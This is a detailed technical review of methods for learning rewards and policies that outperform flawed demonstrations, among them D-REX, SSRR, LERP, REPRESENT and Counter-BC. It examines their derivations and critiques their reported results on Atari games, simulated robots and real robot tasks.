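Q\*bert has by far the largest improvement in the table, but that improvement is weak evidence that D-REX learned the demonstrator's objective. Brown and colleagues explain that the policy exploits a known loophole in the game that gives almost unlimited points. In the T-REX experiments, the Q\*bert policy found a repeatable way to make an enemy called Coily jump off the edge, which none of the demonstrations had shown. T-REX's learned reward for Q\*bert also predicted the true score poorly, so the high score probably came more from behavior PPO found by chance than from an accurate reward.

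The survival bonus supports this reading. It scored 17,074 on Q\*bert without using the demonstrations at all.

#### Was it just a reward for staying alive?

The survival bonus matters for the other games too. Brown and colleagues passed the learned reward for the Atari games through a function that made it positive everywhere, so surviving longer earned more reward regardless of what the network had learned.

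On Beam Rider and Breakout, as on Q\*bert, the survival bonus alone was enough to beat the best demonstration. D-REX scored higher, but much of its lead over the demonstrator on these games could come from survival. The results on Enduro and Seaquest are more convincing evidence for D-REX. A player can make those games last indefinitely by doing nothing, and the agent with the survival bonus scored 0 and 1 respectively, while D-REX beat the best demonstration on both.

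However, unlike the agent with the bonus, D-REX was trained on recordings of doing nothing that were ranked low. An agent that received the same bonus plus a penalty for inaction would have been a fairer comparison. D-REX's lead on Space Invaders is harder to explain this way, because Brown and colleagues don't list that game among those that inaction prolongs.

More direct evidence also suggests that the rewards captured something about the games. Brown and colleagues found a fairly strong correlation between predicted and true returns on new trajectories from better players on most tasks. In Seaquest, the reward network gave a low score to a frame just before a shark hits the submarine.

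In Pong, the bonus did better than D-REX, and both did worse than the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues found earlier that T-REX learned a reward that favored long Pong games without a clear winner. D-REX may have made the same error, since long rallies become rarer as noise increases.

### Would it work for a person?

The demonstrators in these experiments were PPO agents whose training on the true reward had stopped early. Brown and colleagues chose agents that were clearly better than random play and clearly worse than a fully trained agent, which guarantees the gap D-REX needs on both sides. More training would have removed these demonstrators' mistakes, and the agent that learned from D-REX had the same controls and a lot of practice. The coffee user's mistakes come from the joystick, and a clone of that user might be consistently wrong at the moments that matter most.

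The closest evidence about people comes from T-REX. Brown and colleagues trained it on demonstrations, ranked by true score, from novices playing five Atari games. It beat the best human demonstration in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman. This shows that the pairwise loss can work with human play when the ranking is right, but not that adding noise would have produced the right ranking.

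The D-REX scores, like the clone's, are the best of three random seeds. Brown and colleagues picked the best run by its true return, which a real user couldn't measure. If returns are normally distributed across runs, the best of three averages about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. GAIL got the same advantage, so the comparison between methods is reasonably fair, but the comparison with the demonstrations overstates what a user should expect from one run. The user could perhaps watch all three policies and pick one, but that would add the kind of human feedback D-REX aims to avoid.

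### D-REX in recent work

The most direct recent test is unfavourable to D-REX. In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) used it as a benchmark in simulated capture-the-flag between teams of two boats. They collected 50 human demonstrations in which the player chose manoeuvres such as "attack" or "guard" for each boat. A clone of these choices won 99 of 100 games against the built-in opponent, while a clone of the low-level steering in the same recordings won 2. On a long task, D-REX can therefore fail at its first step, cloning the demonstrations, unless someone provides a suitable set of manoeuvres.

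Crowley and colleagues tested D-REX and their own method, SPLASH, using the better clone and the same noise levels, from 0.5 to 1, for both. SPLASH's predicted returns were much closer to the true scores than D-REX's. Over the course of a game, D-REX's reward was noisy and didn't clearly rise or fall when a team captured a flag.

They trace part of the problem to the snippets. A short stretch of running represents the whole of HalfCheetah fairly well, but a short stretch of capture-the-flag may show only defence, and comparing it with a stretch of attack makes little sense. The rule that the better snippet starts no earlier than the worse one also implies that the start of a game is its worst point. A losing team ends up worse off than it started, which is hard for D-REX's reward to represent.

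However, SPLASH had access to the final scores, which D-REX did not, and used them to drop every pair in which the noisier run had scored higher. Crowley and colleagues also compared only the learned rewards, not policies trained on them. Their tests with real boats on the Charles River used the clone. So the study is good evidence that D-REX's reward can be poor in a long, competitive game, but it doesn't show how much better a team trained with SPLASH would play.

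Other recent papers keep the pairwise loss but leave out the automatic ranking. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) uses T-REX as a baseline instead of D-REX because D-REX only adds a way to generate the rankings. *TROFI* (2025) fits a reward to a ranked subset of recorded trajectories with the T-REX loss, then uses that reward to label the entire dataset.

*PROF* (2025) keeps the noise but not the loss. It uses noisy copies of expert demonstrations to choose among candidate reward functions, favouring those that score the copies below the originals. It leaves the last step of each copy unchanged, because noise there could turn a success into a failure or vice versa. D-REX has no such safeguard, so a random action at the end of a carry could decide whether the cup lands upright.

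*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes D-REX as close to its own aims but notes that the method needs the demonstrator's actions, which a video doesn't contain. Brown and colleagues had already suggested in 2019 avoiding this requirement by using a cloning method that learns from states alone.

Two papers from 2026 gauge quality without adding noise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* mentions D-REX as related work but relies on stated bounds on how far each demonstrator falls short. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) use the differences between several demonstrators to estimate how skilled each one is and which of their actions are likely to be optimal. Their method needs more than one demonstrator, whereas D-REX can start from a single demonstration.

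## Predicting how far noise lowers performance

D-REX controls how much noise goes into each run, but its labels record only the order. A run with 1% noise ranks below a run with none, and so does a run with 50% noise. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) argues that this discards useful information, since 1% noise barely changes what a robot does. Its method, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), estimates how far each level of noise lowers the return and fits the reward to those estimates.

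### Why ranks put the middle run halfway

Take three runs with increasing noise and predicted returns r₁, r₂ and r₃. Hold r₁ and r₃ fixed and look for the r₂ that minimises D-REX's ranking loss. Only two of the three pairs involve r₂, and their loss is

log(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)) + log(1 + exp(r₃ − r₂))

The first term pushes r₂ down, away from the better run, and the second pushes it up, away from the worse one. With s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the slope of the loss is

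s(r₂ − r₁) − s(r₃ − r₂)

Since s always increases, the slope is zero only when r₂ − r₁ = r₃ − r₂, so r₂ = (r₁ + r₃) / 2. This calculation doesn't use the noise levels. If the outer runs have returns of 100 and 0, the middle run gets 50, whether the noise levels are 0, 50 and 100% or 0, 1 and 100%.

The derivation is correct if the learner can set the three returns independently. But in D-REX, a network scores states, and a run with 1% noise passes through almost the same states as a run with none, so the two will usually get similar totals. A weighted sum of features is even more constrained. In the earlier coffee example, the average tilt was 0.40 without noise, 0.47 at medium noise and 0.72 at high noise. If the reward depends only on tilt, any negative weight puts the medium run 22% of the way from the best to the worst, even if another position would give a lower loss. So the loss pushes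 the medium run's return toward the midpoint, and this has the most effect when the network is flexible enough to move it there.

### The shape of the decline

To see how returns really fall, Chen and colleagues trained agents to convergence on five Atari games and five simulated robots, then added noise and recorded the true returns. The results mostly followed an S-shaped curve, the four-parameter sigmoid:

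σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀

Here η is the noise level, c is the size of the drop, k sets the curve's steepness (negative for a falling curve), x₀ is the noise level at which half the drop has occurred, and y₀ is the floor. For example, with c = 100, k = −10, x₀ = 0.5 and y₀ = 0, the return is 99.3 at both 0% and 1% noise, 92 at 25%, 50 at 50% and 0.7 at 100%.

Across all tasks and agents, the sigmoid had a mean R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit. The assumption that Chen and colleagues attribute to D-REX had a mean of 0.812. They don't specify the curve that assumption implies, but it is presumably a straight line.

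Part of this gap comes from the sigmoid's flexibility. The Atari tests used only five noise levels, and a curve with four parameters can closely fit almost any smooth decline across five points. The robot tests used 20 levels, so a good fit is stronger evidence there. The agents were also fully trained, whereas SSRR uses a policy learned from flawed demonstrations. Such a policy performs worse before any noise is added, and a little noise can improve it, as with the Breakout clones that never launched a new ball.

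### The three phases of SSRR

A learner with only demonstrations can't measure true returns, so SSRR estimates the curve from a provisional reward:

1. Adversarial IRL produces an initial reward and an initial policy from the demonstrations. The program runs the policy at many noise levels and scores every run with the initial reward.
2. The program fits a sigmoid to these scores.
3. A new reward network learns to give each run a total close to the sigmoid's value at that run's noise level. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the new reward.

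The loss in the third phase is the average of [R(ξ) − σ(η)]², where R(ξ) is the network's total reward for run ξ and σ(η) is the target for noise level η. All runs at the same noise level share a target, which smooths out erratic scores from the initial reward. With the example curve, the targets for runs with 0, 1 and 100% noise are 99.3, 99.3 and 0.7. Matching a target also keeps the scores from growing without limit, which can happen under the ranking loss.

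Like D-REX, SSRR trains on snippets. It scales the target by length, so a 100-step snippet from a 1,000-step run gets a tenth of the run's value. This treats every stretch of a run as equally good.

#### Adversarial IRL with added noise

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced the method behind the first phase, known as AIRL. It trains a reward f and a policy π against each other. A discriminator estimates the probability that an action came from the demonstrations instead of the policy:

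D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)]

Training raises f on demonstrated actions and lowers it on the policy's own actions, while updating the policy to maximise f. The policy gradually becomes more like the demonstrator.

The reward is therefore trained mostly on situations that the current policy reaches. SSRR also uses it to score much worse runs, where its values may be unreliable. Chen and colleagues address this with Noisy-AIRL, which adds noise to some of the policy's runs during training, at levels up to 25%. It weights each action from these runs by the probability of choosing it without noise, divided by the probability of choosing it with noise.

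Suppose there are four possible actions and 20% noise. An action that the policy picks 70% of the time now occurs 61% of the time, so its weight is 0.70/0.61, or 1.15. An action that it picks 2% of the time now occurs 6.6% of the time, so its weight is 0.02/0.066, or 0.30. The weights offset the random actions but keep the unfamiliar states that those actions lead to, which the reward needs to be trained on. Above 25% noise, the initial reward still has to extrapolate.

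### Is the method circular?

The curve comes from a reward fitted to the same flawed demonstrations that SSRR is meant to improve on. Once the policy matches the demonstrator, the discriminator can do no better than 50%, so the formula for D gives exp(f) = π. The initial reward for an action is then the logarithm of how often the demonstrator takes it. For the coffee user, the usual movement that tips the cup would score well, and the levelling rotation that the user rarely manages would score badly. The curve would therefore measure how quickly noise makes a run unlike the demonstrations, which may differ from how quickly noise causes spills.

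However, the initial reward affects the final one only through the four numbers that define the sigmoid. As long as the sigmoid falls as noise increases, runs with less noise get higher targets, just as in D-REX. A wrong initial reward then distorts the spacing between the targets but doesn't reverse their order. The final network can still learn to link the decline to tilt, even if the initial reward ignored tilt.

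So SSRR does more than imitate in two steps, but its main advantage over D-REX, the spacing, depends on a questionable proxy. SSRR also has no target above σ(0), the value for runs without noise, so it still has to extrapolate to anything better than the initial policy. A flexible network could again learn a reward that peaks at the demonstrator's own tilt.

### Results on simulated robots

Chen and colleagues tested SSRR on HalfCheetah with one demonstration, Hopper with four and Ant with ten, all from partly trained agents. They switched off the rule that ends a run when Hopper or Ant falls over, because with it on, a constant reward for every step would correlate almost perfectly with the true return. This change rules out the survival bonus that complicated D-REX's Atari results.

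They gave both methods the same noisy runs, from three sources, and measured the correlation between learned and true returns:

| Task | Source of the noisy runs | SSRR | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Noisy-AIRL | 0.941 | 0.860 |
| HalfCheetah | AIRL | 0.917 | 0.895 |
| HalfCheetah | Behaviour cloning | 0.883 | 0.845 |
| Hopper | Noisy-AIRL | 0.940 | 0.880 |
| Hopper | AIRL | 0.813 | 0.797 |
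| Hopper | Behaviour cloning | −0.050 | −0.023 |
| Ant | Noisy-AIRL | 0.970 | 0.199 |
| Ant | AIRL | 0.615 | 0.335 |
| Ant | Behaviour cloning | 0.649 | 0.621 |

On Hopper, most of the improvement comes from better runs. D-REX's correlation rises from about zero with cloned runs to 0.880 with Noisy-AIRL runs, and replacing the ranks with the curve adds only 0.06. The best evidence for the curve comes from Ant, where the ranking loss does badly on the same runs that give SSRR its highest correlation. Chen and colleagues suggest that cloned runs may happen to suit the ranking loss better on Ant, but they don't test this.

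They then trained policies on the learned rewards:

| Task | Average demonstration | SSRR policy | D-REX policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 2,853 (263%) | 1,619 (149%) |
| Hopper | 1,130 | 3,298 (292%) | 1,574 (139%) |
| Ant | 1,157 | 3,944 (341%) | 2,185 (189%) |

The percentages are relative to the average demonstration. (The paper's introduction gives a smaller gain for Ant and some different D-REX figures, which don't match these results.)

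For each method, Chen and colleagues trained five rewards and kept the one that correlated best with the true reward. As with D-REX's best-of-three scores, a real user couldn't make this choice. Both methods had this advantage, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing either with the demonstrations.

### A table tennis strike

Chen and colleagues also ran a test on a real robot, a Sawyer arm, which they guided by hand through five topspin strikes. The strikes were slow, had little spin and barely cleared the net. A machine fed the ball at the same speed and angle every time. They could not use random joint speeds on the real arm, so they added between zero and eight smooth bumps to each joint's speed. Performance fell clearly as the number of bumps rose.

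| Measure | Demonstrations | AIRL | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return speed (pixels per second) | 123 | 107 | 162 |
| Downward acceleration (pixels per second squared) | 319 | 331 | 364 |
| Successful strikes | not reported | 20% | 75% |

The returns were 32% faster than the demonstrations. In the abstract, Chen and colleagues also claim 40% more topspin, but downward acceleration, their measure of spin, rose by only 14%. Gravity accounts for part of that acceleration, so the spin may have risen by more, but they don't show how they got 40%. The only measure that rose by 40% is SSRR's own learned reward, which isn't independent evidence.

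The SSRR averages also cover ten successful strikes and leave out the failures. All five demonstrations seem to have cleared the net, while the robot failed on a quarter of its attempts. A player who mainly wants to return the ball might prefer the slower demonstrations. Still, SSRR used five human demonstrations to train a robot that hit faster returns than those demonstrated. AIRL, trained on the same demonstrations, produced slower returns and failed far more often.

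### Replacing random noise with weaker learners

A year later, in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, the same researchers (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) raised two objections to random noise. First, its effect depends on when it is added. If a robot stands idle for two seconds, noise during those seconds does little harm. Second, noise may never produce the worst behaviour. A HalfCheetah that acts at random stays roughly where it is, which scores higher than running backwards.

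Their extension, S3RR (the extra S is for "systematic"), trains several AIRL policies, each with a different handicap, and uses their runs in place of noisy ones. The rest of SSRR stays the same. They tried three handicaps:

- Fewer demonstrations, with policies that learn from ten, six, three or one.
- Smaller networks, with between five layers and one.
- Sparser networks, with a growing penalty that drives the policy's weights towards zero.

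Training several policies takes more computation and leaves few points for fitting the curve. With four sets of demonstrations, the sigmoid has as many parameters as there are levels, so it can't smooth the data much.

The results differ sharply between the two robots. The first number in each cell is the correlation with the true reward, and the second is the policy's true return:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant |
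|---|---|---|
| Best demonstration | 1,246 | 1,559 |
| Fewer demonstrations | 0.936; 573 | 0.941; 956 |
| Smaller networks | 0.977; 4,968 | 0.816; 944 |
| Sparser networks | 0.996; 8,022 | 0.741; 952 |
| SSRR with Noisy-AIRL | 0.941; 2,853 | 0.970; 3,944 |

Sparser networks achieved more than six times the return of the best demonstration on HalfCheetah. The SSRR figures come from the 2020 paper, which used different demonstrations, so the comparison between the methods is only approximate.

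On Ant, all three versions of S3RR did worse than the best demonstration. One reason may be that the handicaps didn't work as intended. Chen and colleagues found that policies did well with penalties of 1 and 100 but acted at random with a penalty of 10. Performance therefore fell and then rose as the penalty increased, and a sigmoid can't fit that pattern because it only rises or only falls.

But this doesn't explain why the version with fewer demonstrations produced a poor policy on Ant, where its reward had a correlation of 0.941. SSRR's reward for HalfCheetah had the same correlation and worked well. The correlation describes how well a reward scores a fixed collection of runs, but reinforcement learning searches for whatever run the reward scores highest, which may be unlike any in the collection.

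### Treating the flaw as a misjudged reward

The methods so far treat a flawed demonstration as good intentions carried out badly. Huo, Wang and Xu (2023), in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, start from a person who acts well on a mistaken idea of the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + b · ε

Here r is the true reward, r̃ is the reward as the person perceives it, ε is random noise and b is the size of the noise. Each time, the person perceives the value of each action with a new error and picks the action that looks best.

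Huo and colleagues assume that ε follows a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random values. Under this assumption, a person who picks the action that looks best follows the Boltzmann-rational model for single actions, choosing action a with probability proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a)). Here Q is the return from taking a and then acting perfectly, and β = (1 − γ) / b. Bigger misjudgements make β smaller and the person's choices more random.

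This gives the Boltzmann-rational model a psychological interpretation, but the misjudgements are still independent errors, so they can't explain why a cup tips on every crossing.

#### Adjusting the ranking loss

From this model, Huo and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much return two noise levels can differ by. For noise levels η < η′, the limit is proportional to

d = √(log η′ − log η)

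Their method, LERP, keeps D-REX's cloned policy and its noisy runs. It only changes the probability that the less noisy run ξ is better than the noisier run ξ′, by dividing the gap in predicted returns by d:

P(ξ is better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(ξ) − R(ξ′)] / d))

(The printed formula has the two runs the other way round, which would favour the noisier one.)

For example, noise levels of 75% and 95% give d = 0.49, so a predicted gap of one point gives the better run an 89% chance. Levels of 5% and 25% give d = 1.27, and the same gap gives a 69% chance. The second pair therefore needs a wider predicted gap to reach the same loss, although the noise levels within each pair differ by 20 percentage points. In the sigmoid example above, the return falls by the same amount over both intervals.

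Huo and colleagues criticise SSRR's sigmoid because it must be refitted for every task and has no theoretical basis. LERP needs neither the refitting nor the adversarial training, but it uses the same relationship between noise and performance for all tasks, which was part of Chen and colleagues' criticism of D-REX. The theory also gives only an upper limit on the difference in return, and the actual difference could be much smaller. At zero noise, d is infinite, but the robot experiments include that level, so the implementation presumably replaces zero with a small number.

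#### What LERP achieved

Huo and colleagues tested LERP on five simulated robots and seven Atari games, using demonstrations from partly trained agents. They reported the average of nine trials, which is more informative than D-REX's best of three. LERP had the highest average on 10 of the 12 tasks. One exception was Q\*bert, where D-REX scored 27,968 and LERP scored 9,623, but the game has a known loophole that makes high scores hard to interpret.

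The robot results also include the correlation between LERP's reward and the true return on runs by a better agent than the demonstrator:

| Task | Clone | D-REX | LERP | Correlation of LERP's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 393 | 908 | 1,107 | 0.899 |
| Hopper | 973 | 1,541 | 2,809 | −0.624 |
| Ant | 697 | 395 | 613 | 0.963 |
| Walker2d | 233 | 1,494 | 1,826 | −0.122 |
| Humanoid | 201 | 437 | 634 | 0.964 |

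LERP beat D-REX on all five. It also ranked 92.7% of pairs of unseen runs correctly, compared with 89.9% for D-REX. For the pairs with the most similar noise levels, the figures were 82.0% and 76.3%. The benefit was larger for these pairs, as one would expect if the spacing matters.

As with S3RR, however, the correlations do little to predict how well the policies perform. On Hopper, the learned reward tended to give the better agent's better runs lower scores, but the policy trained on it almost tripled the clone's return. On Ant, the correlation was nearly perfect, but the policy did worse than the clone. Accurate scores on existing runs therefore don't seem to reliably show whether a reward is safe to optimise.

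Huo and colleagues also tried weighting pairs by the similarity of their states and actions, as in Bobu and colleagues' correction for near-copies. This weighting beat D-REX on Hopper, with a return of 2,347, but its return on Walker2d was −7, compared with 1,494 for D-REX. They report SSRR only in the learning curves, not in the results table.

### Teachers with different strategies

Using a single noise curve means assuming that the demonstrations all show the same way of doing the task. But one person might carry the coffee high and slowly, while another carries it low and fast. A policy trained on both might do neither well, and the learner could mistake the difference in style for a difference in quality.

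Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025), in *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, give each strategy its own initial policy and its own sigmoid. Their method, REPRESENT, then splits the reward for strategy i into two parts:

Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢ · R̃ᵢ

R₀ is a task reward that all the teachers share, and R̃ᵢ is the part specific to one strategy, weighted by αᵢ. The loss has three terms. The first fits each combined reward to its own curve, as in SSRR. The second keeps the strategy-specific parts small, so that the shared part accounts for as much as possible. The third penalises a strategy's reward if it can't distinguish that strategy's runs from the others'.

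Xue and colleagues tested this with two artificial strategies per task, which they produced by rewarding agents for behaving differently and stopping their training early. The shared reward had correlations of 0.949 on Hopper and 0.929 on HalfCheetah. When SSRR learned from both strategies at once, its correlations were 0.578 and 0.821, so mixing the strategies did hurt its performance.

They also ran SSRR on each strategy separately, which is the setting it was designed for:

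| Task and strategy | Demonstrations | SSRR | REPRESENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, first | 1,198 | 1,188 | 1,316 |
| Hopper, second | 1,588 | 1,563 | 2,893 |
| HalfCheetah, first | 1,243 | −256 | 3,930 |
| HalfCheetah, second | 1,173 | 2,014 | 3,861 |

SSRR outperformed the demonstrations in only one of these four cases, though in 2020 it had achieved nearly three times their performance on Hopper. The two studies used different demonstrations, and Xue and colleagues don't mention choosing rewards by their correlation with the true reward. Two of them also co-wrote the SSRR paper, so unfamiliarity with the implementation is an unlikely cause of the weaker results. The first HalfCheetah reward had a correlation of 0.913 with the true reward but still produced a policy with a negative return.

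The only human demonstrations came from experimenters who used a keyboard to make a simulated arm move a kettle to a burner, either by pushing its body or by holding its handle. The score was minus the kettle's distance from its goal, summed over the run. Demonstrations of the two strategies averaged −123 and −174, and the policies for those strategies scored only slightly better, at −122 and −169. The policy trained on the shared reward scored −106. The improvement over human demonstrations was far smaller than the gains over artificial demonstrators.

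REPRESENT requires knowing which strategy each demonstration follows. When a third strategy was added on HalfCheetah, the policies still beat their demonstrations, but the score of the first strategy's policy fell from 3,930 to 2,279. As with IRLEED, a mistake that all the teachers make could end up in the shared reward.

### Doing without the curve

More recent methods have moved away from the sigmoid. Crowley and colleagues built SPLASH on D-REX instead of SSRR. They argue that a preset curve could bias the estimated range of returns, and that the adversarial step takes a lot of computation and tends to fail on tasks with high-dimensional observations, such as Atari. SPLASH uses game results to space out its rewards, so it works only when the winner can be identified. It requires the final state of a win to score higher than any starting state, and the final state of a loss to score lower.

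Pan and colleagues assume that several teachers mix the same good and bad behaviour in different proportions, and they train a classifier to predict which teacher an action came from. Suppose two teachers supply equal amounts of data, and 80% of the first teacher's actions are good but only 30% of the second's. The first teacher then supplies 73% of the good actions and 22% of the bad ones, so the classifier's predictions can be used to distinguish good actions from bad.

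But the guesses would be the same if the labels "good" and "bad" were swapped and the proportions were 20% and 70%, so the method needs at least one expert answer to determine which label is correct. D-REX, SSRR and LERP determine this by assuming that noise lowers performance. Pan and colleagues also keep updating their scores with the new policy's runs, to keep them accurate as its behaviour moves away from the demonstrations. SSRR fixes its reward before training the final policy, and the failures on Ant and HalfCheetah suggest that this could be a weakness.

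## Treating nearby actions as what the user may have meant

The methods described so far treat a disturbed version of a demonstration as worse than the original and infer a reward from the difference. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey instead assume that an action close to the demonstrated one may be what the user meant.

The two assumptions conflict less than they seem to. If someone pushes a joystick slightly wrong, many nearby pushes would be worse, but one of them is the push they intended. Identifying that push is difficult, and Sagheb and Losey's method, Counter-BC, uses the rest of the recordings to do it. Like behaviour cloning, Counter-BC fits a policy to a fixed set of recorded states and actions, and it needs no reward, labels or practice in the environment.

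### Deriving the loss

Behaviour cloning minimises the sum of −log π(a | s) over the recordings, where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrated action a in state s. Ideally, the sum would use the action a\* that the user intended. But the recordings contain a = a\* + ε, where ε is an unknown error. Sagheb and Losey therefore extend the loss to other actions:

L = Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ Σ −R(s, a′) · log π(a′ | s)

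The inner sum runs over C(s, a), the set of all actions a′ within a radius Δ of the demonstrated one. The weight R(s, a′) expresses how likely a′ is to be the intended action, and it comes from the policy itself:

R(s, a′) = π(a′ | s) / P, where P = Σ π(z | s) over all z in C(s, a)

P is the total probability that the policy gives to the set. Since π(a′ | s) = P · R(s, a′), the loss for one recorded pair splits into two terms:

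−Σ R(s, a′) · log R(s, a′) − log P

The first term is the entropy of the weights, which is zero when one action in the set has all the weight. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weights and the full policy. It is zero when the policy gives no probability to actions outside the set.

Suppose the policy gives 60% to the demonstrated action, 20% to a neighbour inside the radius and 20% to an action outside it. The weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the entropy is 0.56, the second term is 0.22 and the loss is about 0.79. Moving all the probability to either the demonstrated action or the neighbour would reduce the loss to zero. The loss rewards a confident choice near the demonstration, without favouring the demonstrated action.

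### What the radius does

When the radius is zero, the set contains only the demonstrated action, and Counter-BC is the same as behaviour cloning. If the radius is large enough to include every possible action, P is always 1 and only the entropy term of the loss remains. Any policy that always takes the same action in a given state then minimises the loss, even if that action has nothing to do with the demonstrations.

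With a moderate radius, the sets of actions for neighbouring states overlap. A neural network's output usually changes only a little when the state changes a little, so training tends to settle on actions that fit many of these sets at once. This produces a simpler policy than following every jump in the recordings. Sagheb and Losey claim to prove that a larger radius gives simpler policies, but their argument depends on this tendency of the network, because the loss never compares actions in different states.

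A V-shaped function illustrates the effect. The state s is a number between −1 and 1, the ideal action is |s| − 0.5, and a simulated teacher adds a uniformly random error of up to 0.5 in either direction. The learned policy was averaged over 50 runs for radii of 0, 0.5 and 2. Behaviour cloning followed the noise and learned a more complicated function. Counter-BC learned simpler functions as the radius grew, at the risk of departing from the demonstrations.

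A radius of 0.5 suits this example because no error is larger than that, so the V lies within every set. With enough examples, no flat line does, because the demonstrated actions range from about −1 to about 1 and no single value is within 0.5 of both. With a radius of 2, any flat line between −1 and 1 lies within every set, so the V no longer has a lower loss than those lines.

### Scattered and shared errors

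The same reasoning shows which mistakes Counter-BC can remove. Suppose the coffee cup stays level in a certain state only if the arm rotates by 0.6. One user's errors scatter around that value, while another always rotates too little. Each gives three examples, and the last two columns give the rotations that lie within the radius of all three:

| User's errors | Rotations shown | Common to all sets, Δ = 0.3 | Common to all sets, Δ = 0.5 |
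|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.6 only | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Always too small | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 | −0.2 to 0.6 |

When the user's errors go in different directions, the sets of nearby actions overlap around the intended rotation, but if the user always rotates too little, they overlap around the mistake. A radius of 0.5 is just large enough to include the correct rotation, but it also includes −0.2, which would tip the cup further than any demonstration did. Both rotations have a loss of zero, and more demonstrations with the same bias wouldn't distinguish them.

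Behaviour cloning could also handle the scattered errors here, since the average of the three rotations is 0.63. Counter-BC helps more when each state appears only about once in the recordings, because a flexible network could then fit every error separately.

Reward-based comparison can in principle correct a shared bias. If the alternatives are worse and the learned reward continues the trend beyond the data, the robot can choose a rotation of 0.6, even though this user never went beyond 0.3. But the robot needs a model of the arm, or practice with it, to find out which rotation keeps the cup level. Counter-BC avoids these requirements, but it has no information about how an action affects the cup.

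The overlap can be dangerous when there are two good ways to do something. Sagheb and Losey expect that if people pass an obstacle on both sides, the policy will probably learn only one of them, which would be harmless if either side is fine. But if the steering actions are −0.3 and 0.3 and the radius is 0.4, the two sets of nearby actions overlap between −0.1 and 0.1, and the policy that minimises the loss drives more or less straight at the obstacle. A smaller radius would prevent this. When demonstrators have different goals, Sagheb and Losey suggest separating the data by goal first.

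### Reweighting the demonstrated actions

Two earlier methods also learn offline without quality labels, but they only change how much each demonstrated action counts. *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Sasaki and Yamashina, 2021) introduced BCND, which trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, then trains a new one with each action weighted by the probability the previous policy gave it. Repeating this shifts the policy towards the most common action.

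If 60% of the actions in a state are right and 40% are one particular mistake, an ideal first clone copies those proportions. The second clone gives the right action a probability of 69%, and the fifth gives it 88%. If the mistake is more common than the right action, the same steps make the mistake more likely.

Tests of BCND on four simulated robots fit this pattern. The tests replaced up to half of an expert's actions with random ones or with an action of zero. In one comparison with random errors, BCND's performance was on average 75% of the way from random to expert, compared with 44% for a set of five ordinary clones and 20% for a single clone. Results were worse when the wrong action was always zero. With the settings used, which combine five policies over five rounds, BCND takes 25 times as much computation as cloning.

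Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give more weight to people who seem skilled. Their method, ILEED, is a forerunner of IRLEED and must know who gave each demonstration. It learns one policy for everyone and an expertise level ρ for each person, which can vary by state. With a finite number of actions |A|, it assumes that person i acts according to

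πᵢ(a | s) = ρ · π(a | s) + (1 − ρ) / |A|

So a person with ρ = 1 follows the best policy, and one with ρ = 0 acts at random.

When demonstrators have different strengths, ILEED can do better than all of them. In a simulation with three tasks, each of three demonstrators was an expert at one task and almost random at the others. The best demonstrator averaged a reward of 0.44, and ILEED averaged 0.70. The gain was smaller with human demonstrations of a robot placing a nut on a rod. Across seven combinations of demonstrators, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for a clone with memory, and the two tied when they used all the data.

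Because ILEED treats errors as random, it can rate demonstrators as skilled when they all make the same error. If everyone tips the cup the same way, the best explanation under its model is that they are all experts at tipping it. Pan and colleagues tested ILEED on a similar problem, in which six simulated demonstrators took their flawed actions from the same half-trained policy. Across four robots and two levels of expertise, ILEED beat plain cloning in only five of eight cases, and both methods scored below the average of the demonstrations in all eight. Pan and colleagues developed a competing method, but the result is what one would expect from ILEED's assumption about errors.

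### Testing Counter-BC in simulation

Sagheb and Losey recruited 20 students at Virginia Tech to demonstrate three simulated tasks: crossing an intersection without hitting another car, balancing a pole on a cart, and driving around a racetrack from camera images. They also used 300 demonstrations from the Robomimic dataset, in which six people of varying skill had a robot arm move a can into a bin.

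They compared Counter-BC with plain cloning, BCND, a clone that also used the previous states (BC-RNN), and a simplified version of ILEED without demonstrator identities (Weighted-BC). They trained every method 50 times on random samples of the pooled recordings. Counter-BC's average improvement over each method was:

| Task | Plain cloning | Weighted-BC | BC-RNN | BCND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 10% | 144% | 8% | 9% |
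| Cartpole | 39% | 129% | 51% | 38% |
| Car Racing | 2,370% | 1,179% | 276% | 563% |
| Robomimic | 21% | 13% | 15% | 11% |

The Car Racing percentages are probably so large because the other methods barely moved the car along the track. The Weighted-BC results may also understate the performance of ILEED, which relies on knowing who gave each demonstration.

On the first three tasks, synthetic teachers made uniform errors, Gaussian errors, or occasional errors between otherwise perfect actions. Counter-BC generally did best with the first two kinds. BCND sometimes did better with occasional errors, because the most common action was then the right one. In a separate test with uniform errors of increasing size, the methods performed about equally without errors, and Counter-BC's lead grew as the errors did. In Car Racing, however, every method was close to chance at the highest noise levels.

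All three kinds of synthetic error are centred on the right action, so these tests don't include a shared bias. The human recordings may contain one, but the study didn't measure it.

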